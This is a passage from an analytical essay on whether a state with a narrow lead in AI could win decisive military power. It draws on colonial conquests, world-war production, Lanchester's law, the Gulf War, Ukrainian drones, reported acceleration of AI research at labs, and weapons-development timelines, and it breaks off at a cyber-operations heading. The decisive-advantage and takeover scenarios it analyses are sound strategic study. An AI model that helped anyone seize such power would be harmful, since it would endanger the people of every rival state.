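People remember Cortés because he won. Kokotajlo considers the charge that he chose only successes, and answers that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. He points out that they conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, and that the Portuguese had no other Indian Ocean in which to fail. But the failures are not hard to find:

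| Expedition | Dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque at Aden | 1513 | The defenders drove off his assault on the walls |
| Portuguese ships at Tunmen, China | 1521 | A Ming fleet expelled them |
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida | 1527–36 | About 300 men marched inland, and only four survivors reached Mexico |
| Francisco de Montejo in Yucatán | 1527–35 | Two attempts to conquer the Maya failed |
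| Diego de Almagro in Chile | 1535–37 | He took 12,000 Andean warriors, found little gold and turned back |
| Hernando de Soto in North America | 1539–43 | About half of his 600 or more men died, and he founded no colony |
| King Sebastian of Portugal in Morocco | 1578 | The king died and his army was destroyed |

The defeat at Aden counts against Kokotajlo's claim that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. Aden guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, one of the main trade routes the Portuguese wanted to close. They never held Aden securely, and spices kept reaching Egypt through the Red Sea.

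De Soto failed even though he had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and so had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks was decisive. He also brought more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Atahualpa's capture. He took local chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done, but the peoples he met had many chiefs and no emperor, so each hostage gave him influence over only a small area. The Maya of Yucatán were also divided into small states, and Spain took much longer to subdue them than it took to subdue the Aztecs. Cortés and Pizarro succeeded where one ruler already controlled a capital, a network of tribute and millions of people.

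There is no full list of expeditions, so the share that succeeded is unknown. Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible". The failures are consistent with that, but they suggest that better weapons, experience and boldness were not enough without a suitable target. An attacker today could choose among many centralised states, but those states know far more about their enemies than Atahualpa knew about Spain.

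### Holding what they had won

Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, and Britain ruled much of India for nearly two. Both had conquered large populations that could pay for their own occupation. Spain drew on Mexican and Peruvian silver, and Britain drew on Indian taxes and an army made up mostly of Indians. Neither could have held its conquests for so long with only people and money from home.

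Portugal never gained such a base in Asia. It had about a million people in 1500 and had to spread them from Brazil to China. The textbook chapter *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* describes Portugal's trading-post empire as overextended and in steep decline by 1600, as Asian states resisted it and other Europeans arrived. The Dutch had similar ships, more money and a company built for war. Gateway House, an Indian research institute, counts 26 Portuguese ports around the Indian Ocean in 1640 and 16 by 1670.

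A few of the ports lasted much longer, mainly because no strong neighbour was determined to take them. Portugal held Goa for 451 years after Albuquerque captured it, until the Indian army took it in about two days in 1961.

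## Economic mass and military quality in total wars

European colonisers often fought opponents who could not build the same ships and guns. In the two world wars, both sides were industrial states that could copy each other's weapons and replace their losses for years. The coalition with the larger economy won both wars, which fits Kennedy's account of long wars. But Germany came close to winning early in each, and in 1940 it conquered France in six weeks, before its enemies' larger economies made much difference.

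### Output and weapons

The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compares the great powers' output and the percentage of national income that each spent on its armed forces:

| Year | Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP | Soviet GDP ÷ German GDP | US military share | British | Soviet | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 15 | – | 23 | 22 |
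| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 44 | 17 | 40 | 22 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 11 | 53 | 28 | 52 | 27 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 31 | 52 | 61 | 64 | 33 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 42 | 55 | 61 | 70 | 43 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 42 | 53 | 53 | – | 76 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 | – | – | – | – | – |

The Allied totals include the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, although neither was at war with Germany until 1941. After France fell, Britain faced Germany and Italy, which together with occupied France produced about twice as much as Britain without its empire.

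Harrison argues that economic size decided the outcome from 1942 onwards, and that surprise, speed and fighting skill counted for more before then. The Allies' advantage in output was much the same in 1943, when they were winning, as it had been in 1940. By 1943, however, all the main Allies were in the war and had turned far more of their output into weapons. Between 1942 and 1944 they built several times as many as the Axis did:

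| Weapons built, 1942–44 | Allies | Axis | Ratio | Soviet Union alone | Germany alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 184,200 | 39,600 | 4.7 | 77,500 | 35,200 |
| Combat aircraft | 299,500 | 114,600 | 2.6 | 84,800 | 65,000 |
| Guns | 1,208,000 | 395,000 | 3.1 | 380,000 | 262,000 |
| Major naval vessels | 7,461 | 1,359 | 5.5 | 55 | 703 |

The eastern front fits this account less well. On Harrison's figures, Germany spent about 60 per cent more on the war in 1942 than the Soviet Union, yet the Soviet Union built almost four times as many tanks. The Soviets concentrated on a few simple designs and built hardly any warships, while their allies sent them trucks, food and metals. Germany also had to build submarines and defend its cities against bombers. A state with a smaller economy than its enemy can therefore build more of the weapons that matter most, at least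 if it has rich allies.

In the First World War, the Allies' advantage in output was even larger. Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, put it at 2.9 to one in 1914, 3.2 to one in 1916 and 4.6 to one in 1918, after the United States had replaced Russia. These ratios use output in 1913, but during the war Britain's output rose by 15 per cent and Germany's fell by 18 per cent.

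Income per person mattered as well as total output. Russia and Austria-Hungary had large economies, but much of their output was food that peasants grew for themselves. When factories switched to making weapons, peasants could buy little with their earnings and sold less food, so the cities went hungry. Comparing countries at a similar distance from the front, Broadberry and Harrison found that each extra $1,000 of income per person was associated with a mobilisation rate 7 percentage points higher among men aged 15 to 49.

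The historian Richard Overy objected that such work leaves too little room for morale, technology and organisation. Broadberry and Harrison reply that armies with the resources to do so improved all three after a defeat. In March 1918, for example, German troops broke through the Allied lines and advanced dozens of kilometres. The shock led the Allies to accept a single commander, and they had enough supplies to recover and counterattack. Many hungry German soldiers, meanwhile, stopped to eat the food they found in Allied trenches. The reply is convincing for countries that survive the first defeat, but in 1940 France had no time to learn from its mistakes.

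### Germany's advanced weapons

German leaders knew they could not match their enemies' output, so they relied on better soldiers and weapons. Harrison thinks that German and Japanese forces would have kept winning if numbers had been equal, and that their quality forced the British and Americans to build up a numerical advantage of about three to one. But quality could not make up for being so outnumbered, even when Germany fielded weapons that no other country had.

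The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and the Allies had no way to shoot it down. The historian Michael Neufeld estimates that the German army's rocket programme cost about two billion marks, or $500 million at the time. That was a quarter of the cost of the atomic bomb, but Germany's economy was smaller, so the burden was about the same. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) puts German production at up to 6,000 missiles. Germany fired more than 3,000 of them from September 1944, mostly at London and Antwerp. The missiles killed about 5,000 people, and at least 10,000 prisoners died making them.

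Nobody could intercept a V-2, but each one carried only about a tonne of explosives and could miss its target by several kilometres. All the V-2s together delivered less than the 4,800 tons of bombs that British aircraft dropped on Dortmund in one day in March 1945. Without nuclear warheads, the missiles did little damage for their cost.

The Me 262 jet fighter was more useful. Its top speed was about 870 kilometres an hour, at least 150 faster than the best Allied escort fighters. It first flew on jet power in July 1942 but did not enter combat until the summer of 1944. The engines were probably the main cause of the delay, though people often blame Hitler's wish to use the plane as a bomber. Germany was short of nickel and chromium, which help metal withstand heat, and the engines often lasted only 10 to 25 hours. Germany built about 1,400 Me 262s, but its combat units seldom had more than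 200 at once.

On 18 March 1945, 37 German Me 262 jets attacked more than 1,200 American bombers and 600 escort fighters. The jets shot down 12 bombers and one fighter and lost three of their own. This was an excellent exchange ratio, but 99 per cent of the bombers survived the jets' attack.

The Type XXI submarine could travel at about 17 knots underwater, more than twice as fast as earlier German submarines, and could stay submerged for days. To save time, Germany had inland factories build it in sections, but many sections did not fit together and shipyards had to rework them. Allied bombs and mines then disrupted assembly and training. Germany completed about 118, but only two left on combat patrols before the war ended, and neither sank a ship.

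Fuel and training were problems for more than one of these weapons. After American bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, monthly production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to about 5,000 in September. The jets could burn a cheaper fuel, but the air force still needed aviation fuel to train jet pilots. By then new German fighter pilots had only about a third as many flying hours as their British and American opponents.

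If the jets and submarines had arrived two years earlier, the Allies might have suffered much heavier losses in bombing Germany and crossing the Atlantic. But the Allies were also developing new weapons. Britain's first jet fighter entered service in July 1944, and the United States was building the atomic bomb. In *Comment on Scharre*, the economist Daniel Gross observes that Germany led in military technology when the war began and the United States led when it ended. He attributes the reversal to the science, skilled people and industry that the United States already had. A broad economy therefore helped the Allies make better weapons as well as more of them.

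### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model that helps explain why it is so hard to make up for a lack of numbers. Suppose forces of size A and B fire at each other, and everyone can see and reach a target. Each unit of the first force destroys enemy units at a rate a, and each unit of the second at a rate b. Then:

- speed at which A shrinks = b × B
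- speed at which B shrinks = a × A

The quantities a × A² and b × B² both fall at the rate 2abAB, so the difference between them stays constant and the side that starts with the larger quantity wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

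If 1,000 soldiers face 3,000, the smaller force needs soldiers nine times as good to fight to a draw. If they are as good as the enemy's, they kill about 170 before they all die. If they are three times as good, they still all die, after killing about 550.

The smaller side can do much better if it fights the enemy one part at a time. If it fights three groups of 1,000 in turn rather than all 3,000 at once, each fight uses up the same amount of its strength, so it needs to be only three times as good instead of nine. Speed and surprise can therefore make up for much of the gap in numbers or quality.

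The square law also fails when soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets, because a larger enemy force then gives them more people to hit. In the simplest version of that case, strength equals quality times numbers, and a threefold advantage in quality is again enough. The law doesn't apply when one side can leave the fight, either. The 37 Me 262s faced about 50 times as many aircraft, so under the square law they would have had to be 2,500 times as good to match them. They lost only three because they were fast enough to attack and get away.

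Real battles rarely fit the model closely. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested it in 2004 on daily records from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that none of the simple versions fitted well, so the number nine is not a forecast for any particular war. The model suggests that an AI leader could not make up for having far fewer drones by making them somewhat better, but might do so by attacking the enemy's communications, if that left the enemy's forces unable to fight together.

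### France in 1940

Before the war, the British and French economies together were about 25 per cent larger than Germany's, even without their empires. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser counts about 4,200 Allied tanks in the west against 2,400 German ones, and about 14,000 Allied guns against 7,400. Many French tanks also had thicker armour and more powerful guns than German ones.

Germany's advantage was in how it used its forces. It concentrated most of its armoured divisions in the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French had defended lightly, while the best Allied units advanced into Belgium. The Germans crossed the river Meuse on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting those units off. Most German tanks had radios and could change direction quickly. The French commander-in-chief had no radio at his headquarters, and his orders were often out of date by the time they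 reached the front.

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the best example from either world war of military quality beating a larger economy. It suggests that an AI that helped commanders find weak points and act faster could be decisive even without better weapons. But Germany also took a huge risk. Its vehicles formed long traffic jams in the Ardennes, where Allied bombers could have done severe damage if they had attacked in time.

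Germany took between 30 and 40 per cent of the wartime national output of occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway. Conquerors can evidently exploit an advanced economy even if its people are unwilling. Germany got as much food from France as from all the Soviet territory it occupied, and more industrial materials.

Even so, beating France did not win the war. Britain had the Channel, a strong navy and air force, and access to American supplies.

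### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a comparison for a short lead in superintelligence. After six weeks of air attacks, the American-led Coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in four days of ground fighting. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) reports that the Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war. The most accurate published forecast of Coalition losses was three times too high.

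Better technology does not fully explain this. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air attacks, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. American marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the Army lost of its newest model. In exercises in California, American units with modern tanks usually lost to a skilled opponent with simulated Soviet tanks like Iraq's.

Biddle argues that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. At the Battle of 73 Easting, one American cavalry troop with 21 armoured vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi ones in about 40 minutes. The Americans had thermal sights that could see through a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which marked their positions without protecting them. Their forward posts failed to warn them that the Americans were coming, and many crews had left their tanks for fear of air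 attack.

Researchers recreated the battle on a computer and changed one or more conditions at a time:

| Conditions in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As in the real battle | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
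| Americans advance in a poor formation | more than 25 |

The Americans lost hardly anything when the Iraqis made both mistakes, but over 70 per cent of their vehicles when the Iraqis made neither, even though American technology and skill were the same. This suggests that a technological lead can be overwhelming against an enemy that makes mistakes and much less useful against one that doesn't.

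The results come from a simulation of one battle, and the political scientist Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough for the Coalition to win so easily. Biddle's argument is still a serious reason to doubt that advanced weapons would defeat a capable great power with few losses. AI might weaken his argument if it were very good at finding the enemy's mistakes, or at causing them with false information.

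The Gulf War is also a poor example of quality replacing economic mass. The American economy alone was dozens of times the size of Iraq's, and the Coalition had five months to ship in troops and supplies while Iraq waited. The victory did not give the United States control of Iraq, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

### Measuring power by output per person

The political scientist Michael Beckley proposed in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that a country's power depends on what it has left after feeding, governing and protecting its own people. As a rough measure, he multiplied GDP by GDP per person. The side ahead on this measure won roughly 70 per cent of disputes and 80 per cent of wars since 1816. The side ahead on GDP alone won somewhat less often.

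Pre-war figures from Harrison and from Broadberry and Harrison give some idea of where the measure works. A ratio above one favours the country named first. Figures for Germany include Austria from 1940.

| Conflict | Ratio of GDP | Ratio on Beckley's measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914–17 | 0.9 | 2.3 | Russia collapsed |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Japan won most battles but could not conquer China |
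| Germany against Britain and France, 1940 | 0.8 | 0.7 | France fell and Britain fought on |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, 1941–45 | 1.0 | 2.4 | The Soviet Union won with Western help |

Beckley's measure explains Russia's and China's poor performance better than GDP does. It fails for France, which lost too quickly to use its resources, and for the Soviet Union, which mobilised far more than poor countries usually can.

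High incomes can also make an army more expensive. Economics from the Top Down's *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might* argues that the United States must pay its soldiers and weapons makers American wages, so China could mobilise about six times as many people for the same money. It adds that the United States spent over 100 times as much on its military as Iran did, but achieved none of its aims in their recent war. The essay is fiercely partisan, and one war proves little, but the point about pay is a good reason not to measure military strength by spending.

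### Cheap drones in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 expecting to take Kyiv within days. Its economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's, but it failed to take the city and the war became a contest of production and endurance. Ukraine's Western supporters have a combined economy more than 20 times the size of Russia's but have put only a small part of their output into the war. The research institute SIPRI estimates that in 2024 Russia spent about 7 per cent of its GDP on its military, while Ukraine spent 34 per cent.

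Drones have partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of soldiers and shells. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars and can destroy a tank worth millions. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in early 2025 that drones were causing 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. They also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, so an army needs enormous numbers of them. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024 and planned to make more than twice as many in 2025.

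Neither side has kept a technical lead for long. When jamming cut the radio links to drones, Russia began using drones that trailed a long optical fibre, and Ukraine soon did the same. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025. Russian forces were advancing only 15 to 70 metres a day in their main offensives.

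Some of the drones use AI to recognise targets or to finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. This doesn't take the most advanced AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as a leading data-centre chip. Having the best AI laboratory would gain a country little in such tasks, because its rivals can already do them with cheap equipment. It might gain more if its AI could design better drones or coordinate thousands of them, but the country would still have to build them in large numbers.

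### Winning before rivals mobilise

Harrison thinks economic factors would not have played an important role if either world war had gone according to the aggressors' plans. In 1914 Germany meant to defeat France in six weeks, but the French and British stopped its army at the Marne. In 1941 the Soviet Union stopped the German army outside Moscow. After each battle, the countries with more resources had time to use them and could recover from mistakes that would have ruined Germany.

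Mobilisation took years even in the United States, the richest country. American military spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to 42 per cent in 1943. The country built about 1,400 combat aircraft in December 1941 and about 6,200 a month in 1944. A modern economy might take longer to switch to war production, because its weapons are more complex and it has fewer idle factories. But AI could help a rival redesign its weapons and reorganise its industry faster.

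Economic mobilisation may matter less now than it did in the world wars. Broadberry and Harrison argue that economic resources played a larger part in those two wars than in any period before or since. After 1945, any rich or large country could acquire devastating nuclear forces for a few billion dollars, and they think it unlikely that countries will ever again spend more than half of their income on a war. If they are right, a state with a narrow AI lead has less to fear from its rivals' wartime production than Germany did, but more to fear from the weapons they already have.

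A side with a narrow AI lead could therefore beat a rival with a larger economy if it ended the war within months, before the rival could turn its economic output into weapons. The leader would have to disable its rivals' existing forces or make their governments give up, and also stop them from rebuilding. It would have to do this to every major rival, or persuade the others to stay out.

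## From superhuman AI research to fielded weapons

A state that wants to win before its rivals mobilise has to turn better AI into better weapons quickly. AI first has to speed up AI research enough to produce a model well beyond anything the rivals have. That model then has to help design a weapon, which people have to test, manufacture and learn to use. AI is already speeding up AI research, but the later stages involve much more physical work.

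### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration.

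The estimate is shaky. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Anthropic meets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed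 from current ones. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well AI agents do the work that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex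 coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that the head of Google DeepMind had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

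These findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's success rates measure help with individual tasks, whereas METR and Google asked whether whole models are improving faster. An agent can save researchers hours without improving the next model much if they then have to wait for an experiment. METR also counted models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as a single jump without a lasting change of pace. Anthropic may also be benefiting more from its AI than Google is.

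Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that benchmark trends implied AI could do tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's own data did, and 41 times as long as Google's, at 80 per cent reliability. Messy tasks are common in weapons work, so METR's doubling may not carry over to it.

### Tenfold labour for twofold progress

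Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more. Models improve through both better software and more computing power. If software normally supplies half of the improvement and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

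Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up for Anthropic's researchers, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12-fold.

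Research output can therefore be a very misleading measure of how fast the final product improves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. That did not make the company's models improve eight times as fast. The gap is likely to be wider for weapons, which depend on things that are scarcer and slower than computer experiments.

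### The software feedback loop

In a software feedback loop, better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software further. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

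2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last, and software becomes a thousand times as efficient in a little over two years. If r is 0.75, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, and the same improvement takes more than 17 years.

In 2026, Tom Davidson and co-authors set out conditions under which automated research would keep accelerating. The main one is that the extra research AI makes possible must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress in one field can help by making research in another more productive, as better chip design does for AI software.

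Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI consider a runaway loop about as likely as not if progress depends only on researchers' effort. But they think it is unlikely because research also needs experiments, which a fixed stock of chips limits. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in the other kinds of software they studied, which suggests that experiments matter. They have no good estimate of how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, so they borrow one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that at this value the loop would stop before software became ten times as efficient.

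The formula that limits the economy's total output helps explain why. If researchers and experiments each account for half of research spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.7, even an unlimited supply of researchers speeds up research only about fivefold. Once research nears that limit, adding researchers can no longer make up for ideas getting harder to find.

Davidson argues that experiments would need less compute as software improved, so the same chips could train more test models, and that better researchers would learn more from each test. This is persuasive for methods that researchers can test on small models, but less so for improvements that appear only in very large ones. Erdil and Barnett concede that their evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

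The events of 2026 weaken one of their arguments, that decades of better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR found no bottlenecks in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic did not have a fixed stock of chips, and one might see a doubled pace early on even if the loop later ran short of experiments.

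Even a loop that stalled would be useful. If software normally becomes three to four times as efficient each year, a tenfold gain is about two years of progress, and a leader might make it in a few months. That lead could matter a great deal in hacking or intelligence, but it is far smaller than the century of military progress that Aschenbrenner imagines.

### The chips for a secret model

A developer can also get well ahead of the public frontier by not releasing what it builds. If it worked at twice the usual pace, after six months it would be a year of normal progress ahead of its last public model. A year is much larger than the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026.

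A government could pull further ahead by pooling the country's chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, considered a project that took the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak (0.4 per cent, or $122 billion a year in 2025) or the Apollo moon programme (0.8 per cent, or $244 billion). They estimated that by the end of 2027 a project near the upper figure could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that many AI companies used at the time.

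With that many chips, the project could train a model using about 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. That would be about two years ahead of the trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 could supply it.

Money is no longer the main obstacle. The United States now spends more than three times Berg and Ho's upper figure on data centres each year, but rival companies own them. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. A government could therefore gain a large advantage in AI by pooling existing chips, which would add almost nothing to GDP. It would still have to wait for results,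 because developers prepare for a very large training run with a series of smaller ones.

### From a design to a working weapon

Once it had such a model, the leader could speed up most of the weapons work that people do on computers, such as searching for designs, writing control software and predicting how materials will behave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) makes the optimistic case about speed, arguing that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, possibly including new weapons of mass destruction. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of mental work AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster. Total research effort would therefore start to grow extremely fast once AI does as much research as people do.

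Their argument makes a shortage of researchers look unlikely. It is less useful for predicting how soon any particular weapon would work, because progress could be very uneven. A century of progress in mathematics might take a few months while engineers were still waiting for the first flight of a new missile.

Air combat gives an idea of the delay between success in simulation and success in the real world. In August 2020, in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. AI first flew a real jet, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and first fought a practice battle against a piloted F-16 in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft needed to fly safely. Better AI could have written those changes much faster, but people would still have had to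 prepare the aircraft and fly it.

Simulation can replace more testing when engineers already have good data. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without explosive tests since 1992, partly by simulating them on supercomputers using data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Engineers would have no such record for a weapon based on a new physical effect, so an error in the simulation might go unnoticed until the weapon failed.

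### A ten-year weapons programme

In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Consider an illustrative programme that takes ten: four years of research and design, two and a half of prototypes and tests, two of production, and one and a half of delivering the weapon and training people to use it. If each stage starts when the last one ends, then

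total time = the sum of each stage's usual length ÷ its speed-up

Each row from the fourth onwards adds one more improvement to the row above it.

| What AI speeds up | Research | Testing | Production | Fielding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 2.5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Research, tenfold | 5 months | 2.5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | 6.4 years |
| Research, a hundredfold | 2 weeks | 2.5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years | 6.0 years |
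| Testing too, fivefold | 2 weeks | 6 months | 2 years | 1.5 years | 4.0 years |
| Production too, fourfold | 2 weeks | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Fielding too, threefold | 2 weeks | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |

Speeding up research a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about four months. Doubling the speed of the other three stages would then save three years. A leader that already had superhuman researchers would therefore gain much more from a faster test range or factory than from even better researchers.

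In practice the stages are less separate, so AI could speed up development somewhat more than this suggests. Suppose the two and a half years of testing consist of five rounds, each with three months of trials and three months of redesign. If AI could redesign the weapon overnight, testing would take 15 months even though no trial went any faster. Engineers could also test several designs at once, if they could afford the prototypes.

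Even without AI, governments can shorten a weapons programme by building factories before the research is finished, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. A frightened government with superhuman AI might do the same, so six years is better read as a peacetime estimate than as a minimum.

Six years would give rivals plenty of time to respond. Suppose a rival gets equally good research AI seven months after the leader, which is the average American lead over China. If its later stages take as long as the leader's, it would also have the weapon seven months later. If it never got the AI, it would be four years behind. If it stole the finished design, it could start building prototypes almost as soon as the leader did, and might finish first if it had more factories.

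### Faster factories and trained crews

Robots could speed up production, but they would have to be built first. A leader that wanted 100 times as many robots as it started with would need between six and seven doublings. That would take more than six years at Davidson's estimate of about a year per doubling, or about seven months if the robots could double their number every month.

Factories also need supplies, and some take much longer to arrive than others. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus computing centre in just over four months, when 16 months would usually be impressive. But the largest power stations have taken about five years. An arms factory that needed one would have to wait for it, even if robots put up the factory building quickly.

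The effect of robots on measured output would depend on how many there were. A few thousand in arms factories would hardly affect GDP, but enough to rebuild a country's heavy industry would greatly speed up growth, and the leader would then no longer be a country with a narrow lead and an ordinary economy. The fastest rows in the table are therefore consistent with slow growth only if the weapon does not have to be made in enormous quantities.

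Trained users can also be scarce, as the United States found with its atomic bomb teams in 1948. AI could teach crews in simulators, and uncrewed weapons would avoid much of the problem. But commanders would still have to learn what a new weapon could do and when it was likely to fail, and they might not trust it in a war until they had seen it work.

### Software for existing forces

A leader could avoid most of the production stage by improving weapons it already had. Suppose a software upgrade for a missile-defence system normally takes two years of research and programming, six months of tests, and six months of installation and training. If AI made the research and programming a hundred times as fast, the upgrade would take about a year instead of three. If simulation and remote installation also cut each six-month period to two months, the upgrade would take just over four months, which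 is less than the average American lead.

Upgrading the software in existing weapons is the most plausible way to turn a short lead in AI into military power. The leader could improve thousands of weapons without building a factory, and rivals watching by satellite would see nothing new. The upgrades might help it find submarines in noisy sonar recordings, coordinate drones, plan supplies or choose targets. In cyber operations the software is itself the weapon, so they depend even less on new hardware.

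Even so, software can take a long time to reach soldiers. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from tracking it. The Army had released corrected software nine days earlier, but it did not reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. The US military refused new F-35 fighters for a year from July 2023 because their upgraded computers and software were not ready. Modern networks can deliver an upgrade in seconds, but a mistake in it could disable a whole fleet at once, so a careful military would test even an excellent upgrade first.

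Better software is also limited by the equipment it controls. If a destroyer carries 90 missiles, better targeting might let it hit 85 targets instead of 60, but not 200. Better software might help far more if it solved the problem that had made the force useless, for example by locating an enemy's mobile launchers when the force already had missiles that could reach them.

Upgrades multiply what a force can already do, so they help most where there are many ships, aircraft, sensors and trained crews to improve. A start-up with the same AI would have no forces to upgrade. The United States and China have large forces because they spent decades paying for them out of very large economies.

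## What a lead in cyber operations can and cannot do

Cyber operations need less industrial capacity than any other way of attacking a great power. If a narrow lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage without a broad economic base, it would probably do so through cyber operations.

### What a state could gain

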